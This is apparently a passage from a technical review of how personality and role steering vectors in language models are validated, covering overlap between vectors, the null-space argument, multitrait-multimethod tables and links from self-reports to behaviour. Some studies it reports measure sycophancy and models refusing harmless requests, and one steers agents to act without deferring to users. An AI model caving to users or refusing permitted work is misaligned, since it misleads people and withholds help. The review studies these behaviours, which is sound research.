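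A lawyer's vector built only from questions about law might represent legal topics, and unrelated questions help to separate the role from its subject matter. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues therefore built one vector from the 15 questions in a role's own field and another from the 75 questions outside it. In Qwen, the two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of .79 when they came from the same role and .37 when they came from different roles. The gap was smaller in Llama, at .77 and .55. At a temperature of 1, only a fifth of the Llama cashier's vectors from unrelated questions were closest to the cashier's vectors from related ones. An extraversion vector built from questions about parties should likewise be similar to one built from questions about tax law.

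### The part that all roles share

The six role vectors had a lot in common. The direction of their average accounted for 36 to 76 percent of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84 percent in Llama. The researchers think this shared part may reflect a general shift from adopting any role, but they didn't identify what that shift is. It could be movement away from the default Assistant character, which Lu and colleagues measured with their Assistant Axis.

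In Qwen, the whole vector raised the success rate by 22.8 points. The part specific to each role raised it by 16.9 points, and the shared part by only 4.4, even though the researchers injected the shared part at a slightly greater length than the role-specific part. So most of the effect came from what distinguished the roles, though the role-specific effect ranged from 3.3 points for one role to 50.0 for another.

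Subtracting the average also makes the vectors look more distinct. The angle between the lawyer and law professor vectors grew to between 75 and 80 degrees in both models, but some of this increase follows from the arithmetic. Six vectors add up to zero once their average is subtracted, and if they are equal in length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/5. Wide angles after subtraction are therefore weak evidence that a model represents the roles separately.

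Trait studies should make the same check. If vectors for "outgoing", "anxious" and "careful" share a large component, that component may only make the model talk like a person with a personality.

### Stable vectors that barely steer

Llama's vectors passed the activation tests almost as well as Qwen's, yet they hardly changed Llama's answers. The best gain was 7.0 points at a temperature of 0, and at higher temperatures the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Llama's average score for expressing the role did not rise above the unsteered level in any of 103 combinations of layer and strength, whereas Qwen's did in 37 of 70 combinations.

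Sampedro Mazon and colleagues checked their method for faults by building a vector from the instruction to answer in French. With this vector, Qwen wrote coherent French in 76.7 percent of its answers. The vector also shifted Llama's language but made its text incoherent, so the problem is not specific to roles.

Blas and colleagues steered the same Llama model with some success, so the failure to steer probably isn't a general property of Llama either. On their scale, where a vector with no effect gets 6 and a perfect one gets 10, their statement-based vectors scored 9.1. They contrasted a trait with its opposite instead of with a default prompt, and searched much more widely for the right strength. A failure to steer may reflect the choice of contrast, layer or strength, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the trait.

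### The argument that no steering vector is unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering can never reveal which direction represents a trait, because infinitely many directions would have the same effect. Their argument uses the Jacobian, a table J of how sensitive the model's output is to its activations. J has a row for each word the model might write next and a column for each entry of the activation. Each number in it gives the rate at which the score of one word changes with one entry. For a small push αv, the scores o change approximately as follows:

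o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now suppose there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on any score, so that Jv₀ = 0. All such directions together make up the null space of J. Adding v₀ to the steering vector then makes no difference:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For example, let J have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), so that only the first entry of the activation affects the two scores. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) point in very different directions, but both change the scores by 2 and 1.

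The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether such a v₀ exists. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per activation and a vocabulary of about 128,000, so J has far more rows than columns. Every nonzero direction could affect at least one score, which would leave only zero in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath inferred the null space of J from activations on 200 prompts rather than measuring it. In Llama, these activations varied substantially along only 57 to 63 dimensions, and they treated the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output. But steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect. The number of prompts also limits the result, because if they used one activation per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 199 dimensions in any model. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the low-variance dimensions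 and the null space are the same.

The null space may also differ between prompts. Suppose the scores depend only on the first entry for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt then has a direction with no effect on its scores, but the two prompts share no such direction. A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so v₀ would need to have no effect on any of them. A direction with a very small effect on every prompt would be nearly equivalent, so the claim may be roughly true in practice. Testing it would require calculating the Jacobians for many prompts.

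### What the experiments on uniqueness show

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction at right angles to the steering vector and found that scores for traits such as formality and agreeableness hardly changed. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

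We would expect this result even if exactly one direction represented the trait. The random addition had a length of 1, so if the steering vector has a length of 10, the sum points only 6 degrees away from it. A longer random vector would probably not change the trait score much either, since random vectors have little effect on traits.

The random additions did affect the output. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the additions as long as the steering vector and measured how far the scores for the next word moved. They report shifts 54 to 105 percent as large as those from the steering vector, whereas a direction in the null space would not have moved the scores at all.

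They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further. But a replacement both removes one vector and adds another. If these two changes are unrelated, their sizes should combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle. For formality in Llama, removing the vector accounts for 119.1 units and adding a random direction for 64.4, so the prediction is √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135.4, compared with a measured 136.6. The same calculation comes within about 7 percent of the measured value in nine of the ten combinations of model and trait, and within 15 percent in the other.

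Another experiment compared a vector extracted from the difference between contrasting prompts with one extracted from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider this their most striking evidence that different directions can be equivalent.

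Similar results from two vectors could also mean that neither had much effect. A direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so v and −v are equally valid results. If v changes sentiment, −v should change it in the opposite direction. To show that two vectors are equivalent, researchers have to report how far each one moves the trait from its unsteered level. Venkatesh and Kurapath show unsteered scores only in a plot of the original vector with and without the random addition.

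### What successful steering leaves open

Experiments by Braun and by Moskvoretskii and colleagues give stronger evidence for a similar conclusion, that successful steering doesn't by itself show that a direction represents the trait. Their vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but each had an effect above the unsteered level on average. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note from earlier research that an intervention can even work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

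Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent if they lead to the same output, but anyone who can steer a model can usually also read its activations. If a prompt or a friendly conversation makes the model more outgoing, its activations move in some direction, and researchers can check whether that direction is v or v + v₀.

They can also remove the direction and see whether the trait disappears. To do this, they subtract from each activation h the part that lies along v:

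h' = h − (h·v / |v|²) × v

Suppose a model scores 45 for outgoingness by default and 85 when a prompt tells it to be outgoing. If removing v lowers the prompted score to 50, while removing a random direction lowers it only to 84, most of the prompt's effect depends on v. If removing v lowers the score only to 83, the model can be outgoing without v, which is at most one of several directions that can produce the trait.

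## Checking that steering moves the named trait and not its neighbours

If removing a direction from a model's activations makes the model much less outgoing, then its outgoingness depends on that direction. But the same direction may also make the model kinder, calmer or less careful. To find out, an evaluator has to measure traits that nobody tried to change, and use more than one kind of test.

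### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table for this purpose, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It lists the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. The invented example below has two traits and two methods, a questionnaire and ratings by friends. The values in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, friends | Agreeableness, friends |
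|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | (.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | .30 | (.82) | | |
| Extraversion, friends | .60 | .15 | (.80) | |
| Agreeableness, friends | .12 | .55 | .28 | (.78) |

The reliabilities should be the highest values in the table, according to the summary of Campbell and Fiske's rules in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025). Evaluators then check three criteria:

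1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree (.60 and .55).
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods (.15 and .12).
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method (.30 and .28).

The third criterion is usually the hardest to meet, because a shared method can create a correlation by itself. In the example, the two traits correlate at about .29 within a method and about .14 across methods, so roughly half of the within-method correlation comes from the method. Serapio-García and colleagues compared two questionnaires, which is a fairly weak test because both measures share a method.

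Low correlations between different traits are evidence that a tool can tell them apart only if measures of the same trait correlate highly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared SEANCE and LangExtract, two tools that score text for psychological traits. Their scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. Correlations between different traits were similarly low, and the paper takes this to mean that neither tool systematically confuses distinct constructs. But random scores would produce the same pattern, so the low correlations don't support that conclusion.

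### A version for steering

In a steering study, the rows of the table are the traits that researchers steer and the columns are the traits they measure. Each cell holds a change in score:

D(i, j) = mean score on trait j with vector i − mean score on trait j without it

The evaluator makes one table for each method, such as an inventory, open text graded by a judge model, or choices in tasks. Dividing each change by that measure's standard deviation in a common reference group puts the methods on the same scale.

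Suppose a vector for extraversion has these effects:

| Method | Change in extraversion | Change in agreeableness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | +1.5 | +1.2 | .80 |
| Judged text | +1.0 | +0.9 | .90 |

Both methods show a clear rise in extraversion, but agreeableness rose almost as much. A study that measured only extraversion would have good convergent evidence and would miss the rise in agreeableness. The vector may make answers more pleasant in general, which would raise both scores because sociable, cheerful answers are pleasant and also count towards extraversion. This is a serious possibility with language models, since Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five traits nearly merged into one when they compared models.

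One way to check whether steering raised extraversion or just pleasantness is to measure parts of extraversion that aren't especially pleasant, such as assertiveness and excitement-seeking. If scores rise only on the friendly items, pleasantness is the better explanation.

The evaluator can also steer agreeableness and compare the two rows. Suppose the agreeableness vector raises extraversion by 1.1 and agreeableness by 1.4 on the inventory. If the effects of the two vectors add up, there should be strengths a and b that raise extraversion by 1 and leave agreeableness alone:

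1.5a + 1.1b = 1

1.2a + 1.4b = 0

The solution is about a = 1.8 and b = −1.5. Each vector has large side effects, but combining them still allows separate control of the two traits. If the agreeableness vector had instead raised extraversion by 1.25 and agreeableness by 1.0, its ratio of agreeableness change to extraversion change would be .80, the same as for the extraversion vector. No combination could then change one trait without the other, because both vectors would move the traits along the same dimension.

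### Side effects of personality vectors

Feng and colleagues describe their personality vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly in the same direction, probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. They argue that such side effects are predictable and don't stop vector arithmetic from working. When they subtracted the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one, extraversion stayed high and agreeableness fell. This is good evidence against a single pleasantness dimension, although the same judge model scored both traits.

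Some side effects may have been invisible in this model because, before steering, it already scored 90.8 out of 100 for "compassionate" and 93.5 for "dependable". An "outgoing" vector that also made the model more compassionate could hardly have raised the compassion score. Evaluators can avoid this problem by steering in both directions, or by starting from a prompt that puts the other traits' scores near the middle of the scale.

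Other vectors overlapped more in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), where those for extraversion and openness had a cosine of .68 and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had one of −.55. Removing all of the overlap substantially weakened steering. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), three of the same researchers, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, asked whether traits can be controlled independently. They took Big Five vectors from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 8B and compared versions ranging from unmodified to strictly orthogonal. They concluded that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits fully independent control.

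Orthogonal steering vectors can still have overlapping effects. Suppose the extraversion score equals the first entry of a two-entry activation, the agreeableness score equals the sum of both entries, and the steering vectors are (1, 0) for extraversion and (0, 1) for agreeableness. These vectors are orthogonal, but adding (1, 0) raises both scores by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises extraversion by 1 and leaves agreeableness unchanged, even though it is not orthogonal to (0, 1). To avoid a side effect, a vector has to be orthogonal to the direction the other score depends on, here (1, 1), which may differ from the other trait's steering vector.

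*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) builds each vector while accounting for how the earlier ones have shifted the model's activations. This largely removed the overlap between the five directions, and the paper concludes that the method enables independent control. Frising and Balcells also report little overlap between their regression-based directions. Small cosines between directions are encouraging, but showing independent control requires a table of each vector's measured effects on every trait.

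*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) provides such a table for five traits of AI agents. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B worked through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap measured each vector's specificity by dividing its absolute effect on the target trait by its largest absolute effect on any other trait. The effects below are in standard deviations.

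| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Own effect ÷ largest other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 (tool use) | .94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 (autonomy) | .91 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 (autonomy) | .40 |
| Risk | +0.40 | +1.29 (autonomy) | .31 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 (tool use) | .69 |

None of the ratios was above 1, and the vectors for persistence and deference even lowered the traits they were meant to raise. All five vectors raised autonomy and lowered deference, and Yap concludes that they mainly change one tendency, to act independently instead of deferring to the user. The vectors were nonetheless nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above .09, but most act at different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret.

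The way the traits were measured explains part of this pattern. An agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did, so the two scores always changed by equal and opposite amounts, and neither the autonomy vector nor the deference vector could have had a ratio above 1. An agent that used no tools at all also counted as autonomous. This may explain the two values of 1.29, because the persistence and risk vectors mostly stopped the model from asking without getting it to do much else. The other three vectors clearly increased the use of other tools, so they are stronger evidence of a shared tendency to act.

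Broad measures can also hide differences between vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48 percent of the agent's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, applied more strongly, 88 percent were web searches. Yap acknowledges that more detailed measures might show that the vectors are more specific than they appear in the table. The study tests only one model and none of the Big Five traits.

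### When the traits also correlate in people

Requiring that steering one trait leave the others unchanged may be too strict, because the Big Five aren't fully independent in people either. In the human data that *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports, extraversion correlated at −.44 with neuroticism and at .39 with conscientiousness. The paper uses these values to judge whether correlations between traits in its decision tasks are a fault of the tasks.

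Steering studies can use human correlations in a similar way. If two traits correlate at r in people, and both are in standard units, someone who scores higher on trait i by Δᵢ will on average differ on trait j by

expected Δⱼ = r × Δᵢ

A rise of one standard deviation in extraversion would thus go with a fall of 0.44 standard deviations in neuroticism. In the invented example, if extraversion and agreeableness correlated at .20 in people, a rise of 1.5 in extraversion would go with a rise of 0.3 in agreeableness. The observed rise of 1.2 is four times as large.

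The change in other traits predicted from human correlations is best treated as an upper limit. These correlations describe differences between people, and becoming more talkative needn't make any one person calmer. Correlations between questionnaire scores also partly reflect the shared method of measurement. The right standard depends on the claim. If researchers claim that a vector changes only extraversion, the other traits should not change. If they claim that it makes a model resemble a more extraverted person, the other traits may change by about as much as they differ between less and more extraverted people.

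Blas and colleagues compared the side effects of steering with the Big Two, a pattern in human personality. Psychologists sometimes group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism together as "stability", and extraversion and openness as "plasticity". In 13 models, the researchers raised the strength of each vector in equal steps and scored all five traits at each step. They counted a pair of traits as matching the human pattern only if the correlation had the right sign when they steered either trait, in both directions.

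| Pair of traits | Expected relationship | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Move together | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Move in opposite directions | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Move together | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Move in opposite directions | 1 |

No model matched on all four pairs, and Blas and colleagues suggest this may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But the overall match rate was 46 percent, well above the 6 percent or so (one in 16) expected if each of a pair's four signs were random. Steering seems to reproduce part of the human pattern, mostly the part involving agreeableness.

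The results also don't show how large the side effects were. Blas and colleagues describe their leakage score as the movement of other traits per unit of steering, but they calculate it from correlations. If extraversion rises from 3 to 5 while openness rises from 3.0 to 3.1, both in a straight line, the correlation is 1, although openness has hardly changed. The researchers report that the vectors affected their target traits most strongly, and a table of score changes would show by how much.

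### When agreement comes from a shared method

Two methods can agree because they have the same flaw. A judge that gives enthusiastic writing high marks may do so for both extraversion and agreeableness. An inventory may show the same pattern because both traits are desirable and the model tends to choose desirable answers. This could explain why both methods showed a rise in agreeableness in the invented case. Suppose human raters read the same texts and report changes of 0.9 in extraversion and 0.2 in agreeableness, where the judge reported 1.0 and 0.9. Most of the apparent rise in agreeableness then came from the judge.

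*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion because judge models, which work with text as the tested models do, may share their biases. The study also kept judge models from grading models made by their own provider.

Problems can also arise when the same text is used to build a vector and to score it. Blas and colleagues built their vectors from statements written by Llama 3.1 8B, then trained classifiers on the same statements and used them to score the answers in the Big Two comparison. If the extraverted statements were also friendly, the vector and the classifier would both include friendliness in extraversion. The Yes/No probes in the same study had a similar problem, because they learned the answer word. For their final comparison of steering methods, the researchers switched to GPT-5.1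 as the judge. This was an improvement because GPT-5.1 hadn't helped to build the vectors, but it had written the test scenarios.

Measures that differ more can lead to very different conclusions. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompts, fine-tuning and vectors in four models. To measure emotions, they asked each model to pick its current emotion from a list. They also had it write about its feelings, memories and ambiguous situations, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the text. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B expressed the intended emotion.

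| Steering method | Written answers | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 75 to 87% | 100% |
| One vector, added at every layer | 72.7% | 1.7% |
| Another vector, added at two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% |

The two vectors look equally good if we judge only the written answers. However, the 1.7 percent figure may be weak evidence about emotion, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that adding vectors at every layer disrupts the model's consistency even in simple tasks like this one.

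Banayeeanzade and colleagues concluded that prompting was the most effective way to steer both emotions and personality. Blas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, found the opposite for personality. They thought earlier researchers had tried too few steering strengths, so they kept increasing the strength until the text stopped being fluent. Their vectors outperformed an established personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4 percent. The prompt worked better in two Gemma models, and the vectors failed in a third. Using the prompt and the vector together worked better than either one alone in 13 models.

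This reversal applies only to short written answers to scenarios. The vectors also had an advantage, because the researchers chose each one's layer and strength using the same scenarios as in the final comparison. The final score counts only the target trait, so a vector that raised all five traits at once would lose no points. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more specific.

The ranking of prompts and vectors can even flip within one study. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) gave pairs of agents different personality profiles and let them talk. Judges then guessed which agent had more of a given trait. With Llama 3 8B, they were right 77.3 percent of the time when vectors set the profiles, and 63.7 percent when prompts did. Prompts did better on questionnaires. With conversational wording, the correlation between intended and measured trait levels was .93 for prompts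 and .45 for vectors. When the model had to answer with a single digit, the correlations were .78 for prompts and .15 for vectors.

Cho and colleagues also set all five traits to random levels at once. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error was 20.7 points with prompts and 28.8 with vectors. Always guessing 50 would give an error of 28.9, so on this questionnaire test the vectors gave essentially no control over the full profile. The judges assessed only one trait in each conversation, so the conversations could not have shown this.

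Their own system learned partly by filling in two personality questionnaires. On two questionnaires not used in its training, its correlations were .99, but in conversations the judges were right only 75.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than with vectors. The new questionnaires tested whether the training carried over to new items but not to a different format, so the near-perfect correlations partly reflect practice at filling in questionnaires.

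*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that steer a model's self-reports of risk-taking are geometrically separate from those that steer its risky choices. A vector built from a model's questionnaire answers could therefore change those answers more than its choices.

### A full matrix for simulated users

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to models that play users. Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters, each described in five ways. The researchers measured six Big Five facets with three methods: a questionnaire, choices in everyday situations scored with a fixed key, and written answers graded by a judge model. They tested each facet with each pair of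 methods for every combination of model and description, which gave 360 tests (6 facets × 3 pairs of methods × 20 combinations).

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean correlation between methods for the same facet | .73 |
| Correlation for the same facet is significantly above zero | 99% of tests |
| It is higher than for different facets measured by different methods | 79% |
| It is higher than for different facets measured by the same method | 71% |
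| All three criteria met | 68% |

With personas drawn from two collections of real chatbot conversations, 75 percent of tests met all three criteria for one collection and 63 percent for the other. These fairly good results are evidence against the idea that one general response style moved all six facets together.

Most of the failures came from a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all the criteria in every test, but creative imagination met the second criterion in 33 percent of its tests and the third in 18 percent. The method may have worked least well on closely related facets, since the set included another facet of openness, intellectual curiosity, while the other four facets each came from a different trait.

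These results show that a model can often keep the traits of an assigned persona apart, though one of the five persona descriptions stated those traits outright. They aren't evidence about the model's default character or whether a vector changes one trait at a time. The same model also produced all three sets of answers, so a shared style could have inflated the agreement. When Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with votes from a website where fans rate personalities, the average correlations were lower, at .62 for the questionnaire, .57 for the choices and .52 for the written answers. They point out that errors in the votes could also explain the gap.

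### Building the table for a steering study

A steering study could use the same three methods. The evaluator would steer each of the five traits up and down, measure all five every time, and repeat the measurements with a random vector of equal length. Stronger steering usually has larger side effects, so two vectors are comparable only at strengths that change their target traits equally. One model should write the material used to make the vectors, a different model should write the tests, and people should rate a sample of the text.

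The evaluator can then report Yap's ratio for each vector and method, with a confidence interval. A ratio above 1 is only weak evidence that steering is specific to the named trait. The invented extraversion vector has ratios of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 on the inventory and 1.0/0.9 = 1.11 in judged text, even though agreeableness rose by 80 to 90 percent as much as extraversion. The evaluator should therefore report the full table alongside the ratio, with the change expected from human correlations next to each side effect.

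## Checking that a steered trait changes what the model does

A steering vector that raises a model's extraversion score on a personality test, without changing its other four trait scores, may still change only how the model describes itself. To learn whether the vector also changes what the model does, an evaluator needs criterion evidence from outside the test. For extraversion, the criterion might be how often the model invites a silent member to speak when it runs a group chat.

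### What makes a criterion independent

A link between a score and a criterion is evidence about the trait only if nothing else connects the two. Shared wording can connect them. If a researcher builds a risk-taking vector from sentences about betting and tests it with questions about gambling, the vector may only make the model more inclined to endorse bets. A shared format can also connect them. When both the inventory and the task ask for a number, a vector that makes the model choose larger numbers will raise both scores. Using the same judge model to score both measures can also create a link. And if the inventory answers are still in the conversation when the task begins, the model can match them.

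Measuring actions that anyone can count avoids most of these problems. In Yap's experiment, an agent made 67 tool calls without steering, and 78 percent of them were questions to the user. With the tool-use vector, it made 213 calls, and only 6 percent were questions. This change in conduct is clear without a judge. But all five of Yap's vectors mainly changed the same tendency, so even with a good criterion, researchers still need to check which trait the steering changed.

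The evaluator should also write down beforehand which way the behaviour ought to change. With five traits and several tasks, some association will almost always look meaningful afterwards.

### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If r is the observed correlation, rxx the reliability of the score and ryy the reliability of the criterion, the estimated correlation without that error is

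corrected r = r / √(rxx × ryy)

Suppose an inventory has a reliability of .90, a card game has a reliability of .40, and their scores correlate at .12. The square root of .90 × .40 is .60, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is .12/.60 = .20. Even a perfect relationship between the trait and the behaviour would appear as a correlation of only .60.

Correcting a correlation for unreliability magnifies its sampling error. With 25 models, a standard error of .20 becomes .33 after division by .60. Both reliabilities have to come from the same kind of respondent as the correlation. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, so it can't remove a flaw they share.

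It is better to measure the behaviour more often. If one decision has a reliability of .20, the average of ten has a reliability of (10 × .20)/(1 + 9 × .20) = .71. A true correlation of .30 with the same inventory would appear as .13 with one decision and .24 with ten.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Broad traits predict specific acts rather poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that correlations between the two rarely exceed .20. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found an average correlation of .10 between self-reported self-control and laboratory tasks that require it. *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* reports correlations of .09 to .10 between three of the Big Five traits and laboratory tests of remembering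 to do something later.

Detecting a small correlation requires a large sample. According to the memory paper, a study needs 782 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .10, and 194 people for one of .20. A non-significant result from 25 models therefore doesn't show that the models differ from people.

The task may also be the weaker measure. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted school outcomes better than a behavioural task did. The paper repeats two explanations from earlier research: tasks often measure the best a person can do rather than the typical behaviour that questionnaires ask about, and a task captures one occasion while a questionnaire summarises many.

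These figures give a rough target for steering. If extraversion and a behaviour correlate at .20 in people, someone two standard deviations more extraverted differs in that behaviour by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. An experiment needs around 100 independent decisions with the steering vector and 100 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that size, so a null result from a smaller experiment is only weak evidence that steering doesn't change the behaviour.

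### Self-reports and behaviour without steering

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They then measured five kinds of behaviour: risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, whether that confidence stayed the same on review, and sycophancy. To test sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and counted a changed answer as sycophantic.

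About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the largest models did better. Qwen3 235B matched the expected direction in 82 percent of cases, and it was the only model whose confidence interval excluded chance.

The criteria were fairly independent, since most required no judge and none was a personality questionnaire. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. In their analysis of single models, Han and colleagues compared runs that differed only in system prompt, temperature and random sampling. Such runs hardly differ in personality, so their scores could predict little even if more agreeable models were more sycophantic.

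In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras compared the models with each other, using items written for models. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, covering habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. He kept 100 of the items, which formed five scales with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93. The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 texts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these texts, and three judge models rated all of them.

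| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | The same, corrected | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .47 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .31 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | .62 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | .50 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .31 | .20 | .53 |

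Self-reports and human ratings correlated .09 on average, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. Guardedness shows the mismatch most clearly. People could tell which models were guarded, and the judge models largely agreed with them, but the models' self-reports correlated slightly negatively with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

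Verbosity is a partial exception. Its corrected correlation is high (.71), but the interval for the uncorrected value is wide (−.18 to .70). Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote and .35 with how often it offered further help, so the items may measure unrequested extras better than length.

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with judge models' ratings than with people's. A developer who had checked the scale only against judge models would have considered it valid. The difference is significant at p = .04, but this comes from a single test on a small sample of 25, with no correction for the other comparisons. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the agreement with the judge models, so the usual adjustments for their stylistic biases might not reveal the problem.

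These results rule out a moderate average correlation, but not one as small as the .10 in the two human examples. The high alphas may also make the instrument look more reliable than it is. Contreras wrote some items as direct statements and others as scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Because the self-reports were stable across runs but not across formats, they could predict little about behavior.

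A third kind of criterion does not need raters to score the model's output. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used ready-written answers to real user questions, with each answer linked to traits through ratings by 681 people. For eight open models, the study calculated the probability of each answer and used these probabilities to rank the five traits. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77. Their correlations with the ranking from answer probabilities were only .26 and .11. Rankings of five traits are noisy, and these values ranged from −.80 to .90 for single models, but the gap between questionnaires and answers was significant overall.

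The study also checked whether its answers relate to questionnaire scores in people. Participants rated the answers that matched their own profiles as more similar to their own thinking, but these ratings are also self-reports. We still don't know how well a person's questionnaire scores would predict the answers that person would write.

### Asking about the exact behaviour

The Big Five may be too broad to predict behaviour in a particular task. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as whether they would follow a cautious strategy in the upcoming card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. The table shows the average correlations within models when the questions and the task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones.

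| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .22 | .12 |

The correlation for these three tasks, pooled over everything the questions measured, was .40 within one conversation, close to the human value. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only .06 or .07. But the questions named a strategy, and they were still in the model's context when the task began. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a strategy after just evaluating it. For sycophancy, the correlation depended entirely on this. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive correlation when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

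Honesty provides this study's best evidence that a self-report can predict behaviour, because most of the correlation remained when the self-report and the task were in separate conversations. A fourth task, on implicit bias, gave a stable result in the wrong direction. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped associations, with correlations of −.59 and −.66. The researchers had expected this from studies of people who try to suppress a bias, but an auditor who relied on the stated intention would have chosen the wrong model.

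### Whether a persona prompt changes conduct

Steering gives a more direct test because the researcher creates the difference in the trait. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, measured their sycophancy and self-reported agreeableness, and used logistic regression to test how well each score predicted whether the persona was present. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the persona being present by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = .67).

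Sycophancy is an independent criterion here, but it may not be the right one. Agreeableness predicts sycophancy in people, but an agreeable assistant could keep its answer and disagree kindly, especially if its developers had trained it not to give in. The result also depended somewhat on the prompt. Across three versions of the persona prompt, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest values were statistically significant. A second persona, for self-regulation, had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

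*ActTraitBench* (published in May 2026) is often better for detecting an effect of personas, because its tasks were designed for single facets of the Big Five. In each of its 11 scenarios, the respondent first gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to share, and then a reason. GPT-5.4 converts both into a trait score from 1 to 5. Among up to 94 people, scenario scores correlated .21 to .54 with self-reports of the matching facet, and the correlations for whole traits were .38 to .56.

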